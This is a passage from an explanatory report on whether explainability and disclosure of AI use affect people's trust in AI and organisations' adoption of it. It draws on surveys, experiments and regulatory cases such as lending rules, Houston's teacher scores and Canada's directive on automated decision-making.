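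The broadest evidence comes from *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies that found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If 100 people saw explanations and another 100 did not, a correlation of 0.20 would mean that about 58 people in the first group had above-average trust, compared with 42 in the second. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, so the result is mainly about what people say and does not show that they would buy or use the system.

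Explanations can also give people grounds for distrust. *Trust in Transparency* (Sunny, 2025) reports a study in which seven people each applied for loans ten times from a mock AI system, with various kinds of explanation or none. Consistent and correct explanations were the most likely to build trust. One participant complained that an explanation "didn't reflect what the system actually did". The complaint is reasonable, and the participant could make it only because the system gave an explanation. Sunny recruited all seven from a neighbourhood and a circle of friends, so the study cannot show how applicants in general would react.

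Surveys appear to offer stronger support. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. On average, 83% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if certain assurances were in place. The share ranged from 74% for an independent third-party check to 86% for a right to keep one's data out of the system.

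None of the eight assurances was an explanation of the system's output. The two closest to a clear decision process were a person's power to correct or overrule the system (84%) and clarity about who is accountable (82%). The question was hypothetical, and few people would say that a safeguard makes them less trusting. KPMG, which helped pay for the research, sells assurance services, although the university team carried out the study independently.

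### Trust lost by admitting to the use of AI

The simplest form of openness is to tell people that AI was involved. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*, report that this made people less trusting across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives three of the results:

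| Who disclosed | Whose trust the researchers measured | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| A professor who used AI for grading | Students | −16% |
| A firm whose advertisements disclosed AI use | Investors | −18% |
| A graphic designer who used AI | Clients | −20% |

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports that disclosing AI use reduced trust even among participants who knew AI well and used it often. Changing the wording of the disclosure did not prevent the loss, nor did making disclosure voluntary or mandatory. Schilke and Reimann attribute the effect to doubts about legitimacy, meaning whether using AI is a proper way to do the job.

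These experiments measured trust in the person or firm that used AI, so they provide little evidence about how a bank chooses software. They are more relevant to people affected by AI use, such as the students, and to employees deciding whether to disclose that they used AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of employees who use AI had hidden it or presented AI-generated content as their own. These employees adopted AI without being open about it, and the loss of trust that can follow disclosure may be one reason.

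Not disclosing the use of AI is also risky. Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls even further if someone else exposes it, according to the University of Arizona. They do not know whether this loss of trust will fade as AI becomes more common.

Saying only that AI was used is also a very limited form of transparency. The students learned that AI had helped to grade them, but not how often its grades were wrong. Someone who publishes low error rates might lose less trust, or gain some. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) note that little is known about how the level of detail in news organisations' AI disclosures affects readers' trust.

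If Schilke and Reimann's result also holds in lending, some applicants will trust their bank less after reading the notice that the AI Act requires from December 2027. Applicants still need the notice, because someone who does not know that a model scored her has no reason to ask for an explanation of the score.

### From trust to use

Several American surveys since late 2025 have asked people about their use of AI, trust in it or worry about it. They include NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and polls by YouGov (2026) and Pew Research Center (2026). The table lists them alongside the international study.

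| Survey | Who answered, and when | Use | Trust or worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | 48,340 people in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | 66% use AI regularly | 46% are willing to trust AI systems |
| NORC | 1,090 US adults, November 2025 | 21% use AI daily in private life | 50% have some or a lot of trust in its information |
| YouGov | US adults, February 2026 | 63% have used AI, 23% use it regularly | 58% trust it little or not at all |
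| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | 38% of employed adults use chatbots at work | Majorities think AI is advancing too fast and will put their personal information at risk |
| Quinnipiac University | 1,397 US adults, March 2026 | 51% have used AI to research a topic | 21% think they can trust its information most or almost all of the time |

The trust figures are not comparable. Someone who thinks AI is right "only some of the time" counts as distrustful in the Quinnipiac poll but could easily have told NORC that they have some trust. Such a person can also use AI sensibly, for example to find ideas and then check them.

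Many Americans have started using AI without seeing businesses become more open about it. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share who had used AI for research rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026. Over the same period, trust in AI barely changed, and about the same share, 76% in 2026, said businesses are not transparent enough about their use of AI.

In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues could compare between late 2022 and the end of 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% and the share who were worried rose from 49% to 62%. Gallup (2026) found that 39% of Americans believe AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier but close to the 40% recorded in 2023. Opinion has therefore both worsened and improved while use has grown. The Decoder's *More people get news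 from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026) reports that 10% of people worldwide get news from chatbots each week, up from 7%, and that 44% of active users trust it.

At any one time, though, people who trust AI use it more. Gillespie and colleagues report a correlation of 0.48 between trust and use. In the NORC survey, 80% of daily users had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 20% of people who never use it.

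An invented example shows how use can rise while trust falls, even though trusting people always use AI more:

| | People who trust AI | Of these, users | People who do not trust AI | Of these, users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 50 | 30 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Later | 43 | 36 | 57 | 24 | 60 |

Something other than trust made AI more attractive to both groups, perhaps a better product, a free version or an employer's instructions. Gillespie and colleagues found that 48% of the employees they surveyed worried about being left behind if they did not use AI. People also use AI without knowing it, and so without deciding to trust it. Nine in ten respondents used social media, but 47% of respondents did not know that it relies on AI.

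The correlation also does not show that trust causes use. People may start using AI for some other reason, find it helpful and come to trust it. NORC believes that trust and use reinforce each other, but it asked about trust only in November 2025, so it cannot show which came first. Education and income could also affect both trust and use. Among Americans with a university degree, 61% had some trust in AI and 78% used it privately, compared with 41% and 50% of those with no education beyond high school.

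Trust in AI and acceptance of it may be related partly because of how trust is defined. Afroogh and colleagues adopt a definition that includes "the willingness of people to accept AI", so the two are bound to go together. Gillespie and colleagues use a narrower definition, but they also count willingness to rely on a system's output as trust, which is close to using the system.

They also built a statistical model of what predicts trust. The strongest predictor, with a weight of 0.62, combined the belief that existing laws are adequate with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. Expected benefits had a weight of 0.23, people's knowledge and training 0.11, and perceived risks −0.08. The researchers assumed the direction of each effect, which a survey taken at one time cannot confirm. None of these predictors measures whether people received information about a particular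 system or an explanation of its output, but the results suggest that many people judge AI by the institutions behind it. That would make sense for anyone who cannot judge the technology itself.

Even if both correlations reflected cause and effect, the combined effect would be modest. If explanations affected use only through trust, the correlation between explanations and use would be about 0.10 (0.20 × 0.48). About 54 of every 100 people who saw explanations would then use AI more than average, compared with 46 of every 100 who did not see them. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different studies that measured trust differently.

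### What employees did in a fashion company

Researchers can use a field experiment to observe what people do without asking about trust. In 2022, Timothy DeStefano and colleagues published a field experiment at a multinational fashion company, where employees decide how many of each product to send to each shop. The employees received recommendations from two models that performed about equally well, one they could understand and one they could not.

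When employees felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted more of the opaque model's recommendations than of the readable one's, and their decisions turned out better. In interviews with 14 people at the company, the researchers found two likely reasons. Employees who could follow the readable model thought they knew better and corrected it when they should not have. Employees also accepted the opaque model partly because colleagues they respected had helped develop and test it.

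This experiment is better evidence about behaviour than a questionnaire, but it covers one company and decisions about stock, which affect no applicant or patient. The colleagues' involvement also makes it hard to tell how much of the difference came from readability. The experiment measured whether employees used individual recommendations after the company had already decided to try both models. It does show that a deployer cannot assume its staff will accept a model because it is readable. Letting experienced clerks help test a lending model might do more, and would fit the finding that people rely on institutions and people they trust.

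### When organisations need explanations to use AI

A company can adopt AI even if its staff and customers distrust the technology. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues compared, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71% in two years. Many suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, whose products are among the most widely used, disclosed little about their models, but this has not been much of an obstacle to most purchases.

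Opacity can be a serious obstacle where a regulator or court must approve a system's use. Banks need their supervisor's permission before they use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they must hold. In a guide revised in July 2025, the European Central Bank expects such models that use machine learning to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. A bank would struggle to justify an opaque model that beats a readable one by 0.002 on a credit task.

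American lenders must give specific reasons to applicants they refuse, so they cannot lawfully use a model to refuse people if they cannot get those reasons from it, however much their managers trust the model.

Houston's school district had to restrict its use of an opaque system for scoring teachers. The district judged teachers partly by scores from the software company SAS and could dismiss those who scored badly. SAS kept the calculation secret, so the teachers could not check their scores. In May 2017 a federal judge ruled that their complaint of unfair procedure could go to trial. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

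Public buyers can make access to an AI system a condition of purchase. Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, a federal department that uses proprietary software for administrative decisions must keep the right to access and test it. It is hard to count the suppliers this rule has excluded, because a company that expects to fail may never bid.

Other authorities accept opaque systems. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, the secret risk score, as long as they received written warnings about its limits and did not base a sentence on it alone. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, many of them neural networks that analyse images. The agency relies mainly on evidence that the devices are safe and effective.

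In the United States, suppliers of some medical software can reach the market faster by showing the reasons for its advice. Since 2016, certain programs that advise doctors have been exempt from device regulation if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. The exemption does not cover programs that analyse medical images, so the maker of an X-ray model has to go through the regulator even if its explanations are excellent.

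In all these cases, openness affects adoption through legal duties and purchasing terms, and hardly at all through people's trust in AI. A bank's managers might be entirely confident in a model and still be unable to use it because it doesn't meet those requirements.

### Whether adoption is the right measure

Defenders of openness can reply that it was never meant to increase adoption. NIST wants organisations to assess a system's trustworthiness, risks, costs and benefits before deciding whether to deploy it, and to ask whether AI is an appropriate tool at all, which it sometimes will not be. Amsterdam stopped its welfare model after a trial showed that it worked badly, and this benefited the city's residents.

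Suppose suppliers offer banks ten lending systems, six good and four poor:

| | Good systems that find a buyer | Poor systems that find a buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers keep error rates secret | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Suppliers publish error rates | 5 | 1 | 6 |

If openness led fewer people to use a poor system, applicants would clearly benefit because fewer of them would depend on it. But a researcher who counted only total adoption would conclude that openness had harmed adoption.

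The reply is right about what openness should achieve, but adoption still matters. If people reject a good system, those it would have served better lose out. People may reject a system even when its quality is beyond doubt. Quinnipiac University asked Americans whose advice they would want on a medical scan if AI were proven to be more accurate than a human. Only 3% wanted to rely on AI alone, while 81% wanted both AI and a human. In past experiments, however, people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI was better.

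The reply also fails to account for two of the unfavourable studies, in which openness did not help people tell good AI from bad. Schilke and Reimann's participants lost trust without learning anything about the quality of the work, so their distrust could not have been a response to poor quality. The fashion company's employees were more reluctant to accept recommendations from the model they could follow than from the one they could not, although the two were about equally good.

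A better experiment would vary both the system's quality and its openness. Researchers could describe a good and a poor lending system to loan managers, give half of them the audited error rates, and record which system each manager would buy. If the error rates helped managers choose well, those who saw them would buy the good system more often, and the poor one less often, than those who didn't.

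Suppliers of poor systems have a reason not to publish their error rates. A bank that wants to compare systems by error rate will probably have to make audited figures a condition of purchase, much as Canadian departments must insist on access to the software.
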